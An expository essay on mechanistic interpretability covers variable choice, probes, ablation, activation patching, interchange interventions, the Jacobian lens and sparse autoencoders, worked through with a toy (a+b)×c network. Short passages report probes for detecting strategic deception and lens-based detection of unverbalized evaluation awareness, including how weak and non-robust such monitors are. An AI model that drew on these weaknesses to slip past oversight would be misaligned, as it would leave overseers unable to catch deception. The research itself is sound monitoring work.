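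Real networks also make errors, which complicates input dependence. Suppose on one unusual input the first neuron has activation 7 when a×c is 6, so the output is one too high. A researcher could write this exception into the hypothesis, which would make it fit perfectly. Or they could keep the simple rule and say that the network got a×c wrong, which explains the bad output. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that on many philosophical accounts, something counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may be the better explanation even though it fits less exactly. I find this persuasive, but it means someone has to judge how many exceptions a hypothesis can have before it is false.

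### The sum and the difference

The products a×c and b×c pass all four tests. But we could also describe the layer by the sum and the difference of its two activations:

sum = a×c + b×c
difference = a×c − b×c

a×c = (sum + difference) / 2
b×c = (sum − difference) / 2

On the input 3, 4, 2, the sum is 14 and the difference is −2. Anyone who has one pair can calculate the other on every input, so no record of activations could be evidence for one pair over the other. Going from one pair to the other is a 45° rotation of the two-dimensional activation space, apart from a change of scale and a flip. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rotation to show how two quantities that each had their own neuron can end up mixed across both neurons, with no information lost. The paper treats reading a quantity's value and identifying the direction that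 carries it as separate achievements.

Interventions don't rule out the second pair either. If we set the sum to 20 and keep the difference at −2, the neurons get activations 9 and 11, and the network outputs 20. If we set the difference to 0 and keep the sum at 14, both neurons get activation 7 and the output stays at 14. Both results are what we would expect if the output depends only on the sum.

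However, the difference fails the use criterion because nothing later depends on it. The sum meets the criterion, but it equals the output. Both descriptions cover the same arithmetic, but in the second, the layer already holds the answer, along with a number the network doesn't use. In the first, the layer holds two products that the output unit still has to add.

Different later layers could make one description simpler than the other. If the network had a second output that reported whether a was larger than b, the sign of the difference would determine that output when c is positive. If instead the next layer cut off each neuron's activation at 10 before adding, the two products would be the simpler description, since the cut-off applies to each of them separately.

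Geiger, Harding and Icard give a similar case. The task presents two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One circuit checks each pair and compares the two results. Another checks the first pair and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. The second pair's result does not appear in that circuit, but it follows from the other two values. To imitate a change in the first pair's result, a researcher has to fix a value and also replace the function that computes the final answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm in a technical sense, but they doubt that this is a good explanation.

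In a network trained on this task, researchers also had to rotate the space of activations in a hidden layer before they could match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of neurons.

If researchers can transform the activations, the transformation might do the computing instead of the network. When every input produces different activations, a sufficiently flexible function could identify the input from them and then carry out any algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if these functions are unrestricted. They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. The match scored 100% on tests that swap values between inputs, although models with random weights cannot do the task.

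The consistency condition therefore means little until researchers restrict which functions π can be. Most allow only linear functions, which multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results. This has worked for many tasks, and Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that required a non-linear one. But small recurrent networks store some sequences in a non-linear form, so a search limited to linear functions could miss a real variable.

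### Activations as a program's memory

Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares studying a neural network to working out what a computer program does without its source code.

| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled instructions | Weights |
| Processor that runs them | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
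| Variable, or location in memory | Neuron, or direction in activation space |

An instruction like y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Software engineers who analyse a compiled program don't get the variables' names. They have to divide the memory into variables before they can work out what each one means. Olah argues that interpretability researchers have to do the same with activations, and suggests that this may be their central task.

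The comparison also explains why nobody can understand a network just by listing its behaviour. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Engineers face the same difficulty with software, but they can understand a program because its code is a much shorter description than a list of everything it might do.

A program usually keeps each variable in its own part of memory, partly because processors work on whole bytes. Olah thinks something similar often happens in networks. Many layers apply an operation to each neuron separately, such as replacing negative values with zero, which makes variables more likely to line up with individual neurons. But he acknowledges that many neurons don't work this way, and calls this a "really tricky problem".

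I think the comparison between a network and a program fails here, because a program's instructions name the addresses they use. If a program kept a×c at one address and b×c at another, the instruction that added them would show the boundary between the two variables. A unit in a network can take a weighted sum of an entire layer, so its weights needn't mark such boundaries. Programmers also usually have particular variables in mind when they write a program, whereas training produces no source code that could settle a disagreement about the network's variables.

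The comparison is still useful for thinking about variables that people might overlook. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a Google DeepMind researcher, gives the example of a counter that tracks how many times a program has repeated a loop. The program needs this number, but it doesn't describe anything in the input or output. A network might contain a similar variable, and a researcher who tried to label it from the texts that activate it would probably fail.

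The same essay questions whether everything a network can do involves a variable. A chess program might contain an explicit rule for how knights move, or many small processes that together produce legal knight moves. In the second case, a search for the variable would fail, because the knowledge lies in how the whole system behaves.

### How philosophers choose variables

Scientists in other fields also have to choose the right variables. The physicist Herbert Callen wrote that this choice is "often the most crucial step in the solution" of a problem. Philosophers call this the problem of variable choice, and their usual example is cholesterol.

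Suppose that LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* describes how some studies of total cholesterol alone find that more is harmful and others find the opposite, because different diets change the two kinds by different amounts. An instruction to bring someone's total to 200 could mean 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL, or 120 and 80. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* notes that this ambiguity would remain even in a perfect study with no random error.

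The sum in the two-neuron network is a total, like total cholesterol, but setting it has an unambiguous effect. Setting the sum to 20 doesn't determine the values of the two neurons, but the output is 20 in every case. Whether a total makes a good variable depends on how the rest of the system uses its parts. If a second output used only the first neuron, the effect of setting the sum would be as ambiguous as it is for total cholesterol.

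*A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) sets out seven standards that the philosopher James Woodward proposed for choosing variables in causal explanations. The comparison below applies these standards to the two pairs.

| Woodward's standard | a×c and b×c | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear what setting the variable means | Yes | Yes, if the other one stays fixed |
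| Setting it has unambiguous effects | Yes | Yes, though the difference has none |
| It can change independently of the others | Yes | Yes |
| Given its direct causes, it tells us nothing more about anything except its effects | Yes | Yes |
| Causes fix their effects exactly, or nearly so | Yes | Yes |
| The relationships hold when background conditions change | Yes | Yes |
| A diagram of the variables shows the real causal dependencies | Yes | Yes, with no arrow from the difference to the output |

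The standards eliminate some candidates. The reading a+b−1 fails the stability standard because it matches the first neuron only on special inputs. A set containing both products and their sum fails the independence standard because changing the sum requires changing at least one product. But the standards don't distinguish between the two pairs.

Counting arrows doesn't help much. The diagram for the products has six arrows, and the one for the sum and difference has seven. Without the unused difference, the second diagram has only four arrows, which makes it the simplest, but it shows the least about how the network gets its answer.

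Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects more generally that accounts of explanation based on interventions, including Woodward's, don't constrain the choice of variables enough to show why a high-level explanation is sometimes best. The two-neuron network partly supports her, because we can intervene on it in any way we like and still have two good descriptions.

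Rice instead objects that Woodward's standards help only when the goal is a causal explanation. He argues that scientists should start from what they have to build a model with, including their measurements, data and mathematical methods. They can then claim only that their variables are the best of those they could have used. Measurement hardly limits research on neural networks, but methods do. Researchers look for linear variables partly because they know how to find them.

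### Which variables are the right ones

The "right" variables in a network may mean the ones the network uses, the ones that best support prediction and control, or the ones people can understand. These can differ even in our tiny example.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the first meaning. They call an explanation faithful only if its steps match what happens inside the model, and they argue that each model has a single ideal explanation of this kind. By their standard, "add a and b, then multiply by c" is wrong for the two-neuron network, even though it gives the correct output every time. It is less clear how their standard applies to the two pairs. The products match the neurons directly, while the sum and difference match them after a simple conversion, and whether that counts as a match is a judgment call.

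Williams and colleagues reject the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition". They would judge a set of variables by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network, which may vary with the task. Someone who only wants to control the output of the two-neuron network should use the sum, since that single number is enough. Someone who wants to trace errors should use the products, because an error in the network's reading of b affects only one product, b×c, but affects both the sum and the difference.

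Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasize predicting new cases. If a child can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces are alike by comparing the results for each pair, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child then fails, the variable we took to mean "same" must have meant something narrower. A hypothesis about a network can likewise fail on inputs nobody used to find its variables.

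Whether people can understand a variable is a poor test of whether the network uses it. The sum a+b would be the easiest variable to explain, but it isn't in the layer. Olah is dissatisfied with defining a feature as a property that people can put into words, because this excludes any feature they don't understand. But he thinks it would be too loose to count every function of the input, since "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as "car". He prefers to define features as the independent units that a network's activations divide into, though he admits this is vague.

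I think a description must first be true of the network. A researcher's goals can reasonably decide between descriptions that pass the same tests, but they can't justify one that fails. Harden and Young would have been wrong about hexosediphosphate whatever their goals, because yeast turns it into alcohol. Saying that the two-neuron layer contains a+b is the same kind of mistake. A researcher can still describe the layer by the sum and difference, as long as they don't also claim that the network uses the difference.

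## Probes and interventions: what can be read and what is used

Researchers commonly check a proposed variable in one of two ways. They can try to predict its value from the activations, which tests whether the variable is recoverable, or they can change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected, which tests whether the network uses it. A variable can be recoverable without being used, although the two are easy to confuse. Similarly, a chemist could detect methylglyoxal even though it was not a step on the pathway.

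### How to train a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers that a sentence has a plural subject. They collect a few thousand sentences, label each one singular or plural, run the model on them, and save the activation vector h from one layer. A linear probe then computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

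Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until plural sentences get high scores and singular ones get low scores. The language model itself does not change.

The researcher then tests the probe on sentences that were not used to train it. They may report its accuracy or its AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen plural sentence higher than a randomly chosen singular one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

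Most researchers prefer linear probes because a more flexible probe could do the computing in place of the network. They restrict variables to linear functions for the same reason.

### A probe for a+b

In the network that computes (a+b)×c, two neurons hold a×c and b×c, and nothing in that layer holds a+b. Suppose c is 2 in all the training data. Half the sum of the two neurons is then a+b, and a linear probe will find this formula.

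| Input (a, b, c) | Activations | True a+b | Half the sum of the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 2 | 6 and 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 5, 1, 2 | 10 and 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 7, 2 | 4 and 14 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 5 and 10 | 3 | 7.5 |

The probe makes no errors on the first three inputs, and it would make none on a million more with c equal to 2. Testing it on held-out data doesn't reveal the mistake if c is 2 there as well. The mistake appears only when c isn't 2, as in the input 1, 2, 5, where the probe returns 7.5 instead of 3.

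Properties of real text are often correlated. For example, French passages mention Paris more often than Spanish passages do, so a probe for a passage's language may partly detect its topic.

More varied data would fix this problem, but a probe can be accurate on every possible input and still read a quantity the network doesn't use. In this network, for example, a linear probe can perfectly read the unused difference a×c − b×c.

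### Random labels and removed directions

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much of a probe's success came from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so a probe could only succeed by memorizing each word's label.

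On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's success on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it learned random labels almost as well. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity. A selective probe is better evidence that the layer contains the information in an accessible form, but the network may still not use it.

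Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe on the activations of BERT, another language model, and removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do better than guessing. Then they had BERT predict words from the reduced activations.

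Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's representations lowered its accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Removing the information about whether a word begins a phrase left accuracy at 94%, even though a probe could read that property with 85% accuracy. Across the properties tested, how well a probe could read one was a poor guide to how much it mattered for predicting words.

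Removing random directions controls for the number of dimensions removed, but not for the other information that was lost. Erasing part of speech removed 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which probably also carried information correlated with part of speech, such as how common a word is. So the drop to 62% shows that BERT's predictions depend on something in those dimensions, which may or may not be part of speech.

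For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the network uses what a probe reads. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive responses from honest ones, and reached AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on their test sets. Such a probe can work by picking up a side effect of deception, but it may fail in a new situation where that side effect is missing. The researchers did not consider their probes reliable enough to serve as a robust defence.

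### Ablation and patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes part of a network's activity, usually by setting it to zero or its average value. In the two-neuron network, setting the first neuron to zero on the input 3, 4, 2 lowers the output from 14 to 8, so the network must be using that neuron.

If a neuron's activation always lies between 50 and 60, replacing it with zero gives the rest of the network a value it has never received, and the output may change for that reason alone. Replacing it with the neuron's average activation is usually a milder intervention.

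An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because the network may make up for the loss. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same 48 layers four times. They removed the direction for a concept that the answer depended on, but only during the second pass. All 42 answers they checked stayed correct, because the later passes rebuilt the concept from what remained. When they removed ten directions during the same pass, only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct. The first ablation alone might have led someone to conclude that the second pass didn't matter.

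In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output shifts toward the first's. The copied values come from a real run, so each is at least a value the network produces by itself.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) used patching on questions that ask a model for the capital of the country a given city is in. The experiment replaced the whole activation vector at the city's last token with the one from a question about a city in another country. In layers 4 to 12, this changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82–84% of prompts. The rate fell to 58% at layer 20 and to zero at layer 24. Patching the last token of the prompt instead had almost no effect up to layer 20 and changed the answer completely at layer 24. Information about the answer has therefore moved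 from the city's position to the end of the prompt by layer 24.

Swapping in a city from the same country left the answer unchanged 99% of the time. This would happen if the copied vector contained the country, but also if the model went straight from the city to the capital, since two cities in one country share a capital. Copying a whole vector transfers everything in it, so this experiment can locate the information without identifying the variable.

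### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is a patch that tests a specific hypothesis. The researcher starts with an algorithm that the network might be running and a proposed location in the network for one of the algorithm's variables. They run the network on a base input, but replace the value at that location with its value on a second input, the source. Then they make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

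For example, suppose the hypothesis is that the first neuron holds P = a×c and the output is P + b×c. With 3, 4, 2 as the base and 1, 2, 5 as the source, the first neuron changes from 6 to 5, and the network and the algorithm both output 5 + 8 = 13.

Interchange accuracy is the proportion of input pairs on which the two agree:

accuracy = (number of pairs where network output after the swap = algorithm output after the swap) / (number of pairs tested)

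This is a stricter test than a probe, because the hypothesis has to predict which new output will appear. But its result also depends on the choice of inputs. Consider the false hypothesis that the network adds a and b first and stores a+b as half the sum of the neurons.

| Base | Source | Half-sum copied from source | Network output | Output the hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 2 | 5, 6, 2 | 11 | 22 | 11 × 2 = 22 |
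| 3, 4, 2 | 1, 2, 5 | 7.5 | 15 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

The hypothesis passes whenever the base and source have the same c, because the factor of c that it leaves out is the same in both. If 90 of 100 test pairs have matching values of c, a false hypothesis gets an interchange accuracy of 90%. The data that made the probe's result misleading would make the intervention's result misleading too, for the same reason. Researchers need inputs for which rival hypotheses predict different outputs, and they have to think of the rivals to choose those inputs. Even then, two different algorithms can sometimes both get perfect scores.

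### Waking up an unused pathway

Large networks rarely represent a variable in a single neuron, so researchers often search for a direction that maximizes interchange accuracy. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that this search can find a direction that achieves high accuracy for the wrong reason.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The first unit equals x, but nothing reads it. The second is always 0, although the output would respond to it if it ever changed. The third also equals x, and it is the one that determines the output:

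output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit)

The next candidate variable is the sum of the first two units, which is 3 on input 3 and 5 on input 5. An intervention along this direction raises the sum from 3 to 5 by adding 1 to each of the two units.

| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 3 after the swap | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

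The output becomes 5, as it would if the first two units carried the variable. But the network never uses them. The first unit holds information that normally doesn't affect the output, and the intervention sends that information through an otherwise inactive pathway. Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2, an older language model, on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence.

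A proposed check is to split the direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, then repeat the swap with only the part that does. In the three-unit network, the effect then disappears because the second unit is 0 on both inputs.

Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that good explanations would also fail this standard. In the two-neuron network, for example, the output depends only on the sum of the neurons, and the direction of the first neuron is an equal mixture of the sum and the difference. If we drop the part along the difference, swapping from 1, 2, 5 into 3, 4, 2 gives 15 instead of 13, so a×c would fail the check even though the network computes it. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions in GPT-2 came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

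Both sides have a point, and the two small networks suggest that an intervention is more trustworthy if it produces only states the network can reach by itself. Swapping a×c leaves the neurons at 5 and 8, which the network also produces on the input 5, 8, 1. The swap in the three-unit network sets the second unit to 1, which no input does. This is easy to check with three units but harder with thousands, because each unit's value can look normal even when the network would never produce the combination.

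### The Jacobian lens

To use probes or interchange interventions, a researcher must first propose a variable to test. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead produces a list of candidate variables. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The idea is to describe an activation vector by the words it tends to make the model say, either immediately or later on. To measure this, the researchers consider a very small change to one number in the vector at some layer, and calculate how much each number in the model's final vector changes as a result. A table of all these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They calculate it for many positions in a thousand short texts, including the effects on later positions, and average the results:

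J = average of (change in final vector at this or a later position) / (change in vector at layer ℓ)

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation vector h, they multiply it by J, rescale the result, and apply W, the matrix that produces the model's own token scores:

readout = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest scores form the readout.

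Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and keeps those common to many, but it also makes the lens approximate. In the (a+b)×c network, a small increase in a raises the output by c times as much, so the rate of change is 2 when c is 2 and 5 when c is 5. If those two values are equally common, the average rate is 3.5, which is wrong for both. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the J-lens as a linear approximation of this kind and find that it mainly reflects a few concepts the model is likely to express soon.

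The older logit lens skips the Jacobian and applies W directly to activations in the middle layers. It works fairly well late in the network but gives mostly noise earlier. The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's eventual output, which tends to hide the intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues give an example in which the model must identify the planet Mars to reach the answer "red". Across successive layers, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 of 100 onward.

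Claude Opus 4.5 was also given the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. First 21 reached the top of the readout, then 42 about eight layers later (on the same scale of 100), and finally the answer, 49. Unlike the two-neuron network, this model seems to add first. Patching experiments confirmed that each number affected the answer at the same layers where it appeared in the readout.

### Swapping a concept nobody mentioned

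Each token has its own J-lens direction at each layer, so researchers can also use the lens to intervene. To exchange "spider" for "ant", they measure how much of each direction the activation vector contains and swap the two amounts. In symbols, V contains the two directions, c = V⁺h gives the two amounts (V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V), and

new h = h + V(swapped c − c)

The swap changes a vector with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" into one with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The vector's components at right angles to both directions stay the same. Because the swap uses values already in the vector, the researchers don't need to run a second prompt about ants, as they would for an interchange intervention.

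Such a swap changed the model's answer for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs from 8 to 6. Swaps also affected planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally ended the next line with "the coming fight". When "fight" was replaced with "light" in the model's activations before it wrote that line, the line ended with "the morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

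Gurnee and colleagues systematically tested swaps on 50 factual questions that each required one unspoken step. They replaced the intermediate concept with a random alternative of the same type, and counted the swap as successful if the answer matching the new concept became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often.

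Such a swap could also work by changing the answer directly, if the direction for "spider" contains a little of "8" and the direction for "ant" a little of "6". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier, as expected if the model determines the animal before the number of legs.

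Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a related possibility in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, that the model's representations of "France" and "Paris" might both contain a general French component, which the model combines with a request for a capital city without identifying a country. He thinks the difference in timing makes this unlikely, though in his team's replication the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts. The evidence for a separate country step is therefore good on average but weaker for some questions.

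If "France" is a variable that many later computations use, a single swap should change all of their results. The researchers replaced France with China in prompts about its capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the same kind of swap succeeded 76 times, and 101 times when its strength was doubled. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred where the lens had barely detected the original concept, which could mean either that the model didn't use the concept or that the lens had the wrong direction for it.

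### What a probe picks up

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to examine ordinary probes. For each unspoken concept, they computed a probe direction by averaging the activations over prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They then split this direction into the best approximation they could build from 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance.

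| What they swapped, on 90 questions | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens direction for the concept's name | 60% |
| The J-lens part of the probe | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest of the probe, with the concept's J-lens amounts held fixed | 6% |

The small part of the probe accounted for most of its effect on the answer. The rest had an effect mostly because later layers wrote the concept back into the J-lens directions, so that effect nearly vanished when the researchers held those directions fixed. A probe can therefore identify a concept correctly and still point mostly in directions that hardly affect the answer.

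### Reading without using, and using without reading

Even when a concept appears in a J-lens readout, that doesn't show the model is using it. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, with four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all four.

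They then replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French". The model said that the passage was in French and, when asked for an author, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it kept writing fluent Spanish and could still spot a French sentence among Spanish ones. The concept could be read in every task, but replacing it made a difference in only half of them.

The opposite also happened, when Sonnet 4.5 evidently used a count that the J-lens didn't detect. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, the model has to track how many characters are in the current line. It broke the lines in about the right places, yet no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

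A network may use a variable in one task but not in another, even when the variable's activations look similar in both. The claim that "the network uses the language of the passage" is too vague to test until a researcher specifies which output depends on the language and where in the network that dependence lies.

### The limits of the lens

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can only name concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text the model reads) appears as two words, and "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues found that readouts and swaps became much less reliable for longer names. They built an extension that averages activations from passages leading up to a given word. They used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, which changed the model's answer for the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s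 composer from Russian to German. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derived directions for longer concepts in another way and tested them on five models. Its swaps promoted the intended answer in 27.6–60.9% of trials, compared with less than 5% for random directions.

A readout is also just a list, so it may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, and its readouts from early layers are noisy. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or store them in a form that the lens can't read.

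Anthropic published invited responses from outside researchers in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The original paper claimed that the J-lens concepts resemble the global workspace described by a theory of human consciousness, in which a small amount of information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations have a privileged role in reasoning and report. They want more evidence that these belong to a single system, since separate mechanisms could produce similar results. They also expect the model's real concepts to match tokens only roughly. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may be three tokens for one concept, while a concept like "sheepdog" may have no token of its own.

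Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, raise a similar problem about counting. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 J-lens directions are active at a time, but several of these may describe different aspects of one idea. If so, researchers still have to decide which tokens belong together before they can treat the list of tokens as a list of variables.

Wang and Reid repeated the experiments on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. Two-step swaps succeeded in 52% of trials, close to the result for Haiku 4.5, although Qwen answered only 63% of the questions correctly before any intervention. When they removed the direction of a concept that the question depended on, 72% of the correct answers stayed correct, compared with all of them when they removed the direction of an unrelated word. The effect is therefore specific to the concept, but in most cases the model still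 answered correctly without that direction.

Other results did not carry over. Gurnee and colleagues had found that models could often report a concept injected into their activations, but Qwen never did. When the task was to bring a concept to mind, the concept also failed to appear in Qwen's readout. Wang and Reid argue that this second failure occurred because the lens cannot detect anything that isn't influencing the next token. That seems too strong as a general rule. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while thinking about citrus fruits, and "orange" ranked first in the readout across several layers. But Wang and Reid are right to warn that if a concept doesn't appear, the model may either lack it or have it in a form that does not yet affect its output.

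The lens can also be a weak detector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens readouts to predict whether a specially trained model was about to produce a known marker. Anthropic's version of the readout had a median AUC of 0.531 across four sets of prompts, barely better than guessing. A version with a longer list of relevant words reached 0.717, with results ranging from 0.516 to 0.821 across the sets. How well the lens worked depended heavily on which words the researchers looked for.

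One attempt to replicate the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens failed. It compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. More data and different settings didn't change the outcome.

Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, so this result is less damaging than it seems. They consider the poor prediction an advantage, because a lens that goes straight to the answer hides the steps before it. The GPT-2 test also covered the few tokens after the next one, where the J-lens might have been expected to do better, but it did worse there too. Neither comparison tested whether the lens could find an unspoken intermediate concept.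 Settling that for GPT-2 would require questions that have a known middle step and that such a small model can answer. Someone would then have to replace the middle step with a different one and check whether the answer changes to match.

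## Sparse dictionaries and what reconstruction error measures

A J-lens readout contains only concepts named in the model's vocabulary, and a probe detects only a quantity that a researcher has already thought of. Sparse dictionary learning needs no names or labels. It automatically searches a layer's activations for a set of directions such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each activation vector. Researchers then read the texts that activate each direction and try to work out what it represents.

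Researchers judge a dictionary largely by its reconstruction error, the part of the activation vector that it fails to reproduce. Very different dictionaries can have the same error, even zero, so a small error is weaker evidence than many have assumed that a dictionary contains the network's own variables.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers usually build a sparse dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that copies activation vectors. They first save a large number of vectors from one layer of a language model, often hundreds of millions. For each vector h, the autoencoder's encoder computes an activity for every dictionary feature:

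z = f(W h + b)

W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. The function f makes most of the activities zero. In the simplest design, it replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction d by its activity and adds up the results, together with a constant vector c:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

The vector ĥ is the reconstruction. A dictionary usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 activations in Google's Gemma-2-2B (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*).

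Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between h and ĥ. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without a penalty, such a large dictionary could copy each neuron separately, which would reconstruct h perfectly, but we would learn nothing from it. Every direction must have length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activities smaller.

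Several newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps only the k largest activities for each vector. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some vectors can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activity below it to zero. Matryoshka dictionaries are nested, so the features in the smallest one must give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves.

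All of these designs assume that an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, each with a positive weight. They also give each feature a single direction, which doesn't suit every variable. In GPT-2, for instance, the days of the week form a circle, so a dictionary has to divide one two-dimensional variable among several features. Most importantly, they assume that the sparsest accurate description is also the one the network uses. The loss doesn't test this, because it doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations.

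### Two measures of a good copy

Researchers often report reconstruction error as explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean of h‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the average vector scores 0.

Squared reconstruction error weights errors in every direction equally, although some affect the network's output more than others. In the network that computes (a+b)×c, the last two neurons have activations 6 and 8 on one input, and the output is their sum, 14. Reconstructing them as 7 and 7 or as 7 and 9 gives the same squared error of 2, but the first leaves the output at 14 and the second changes it to 16.

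For this reason researchers also put the reconstruction into the running model in place of the original activations. They measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token, using the model's own loss, which is higher when it gives the correct token a lower probability. The result is a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

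Suppose a model's loss is normally 3.0, but rises to 3.1 when the reconstruction replaces the activations and to 8.0 when zeros replace them. The dictionary then recovers 4.9/5.0, or 98%, of the increase caused by the zeros. The score is this high partly because replacing a whole layer with zeros does so much damage. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a dictionary of only 768 features recovered 91.5% of the loss in GPT-2, and one of 98,304 features recovered 98.0%. When they compared against average activations instead of zeros, the scores were 87.6% and 97.0%.

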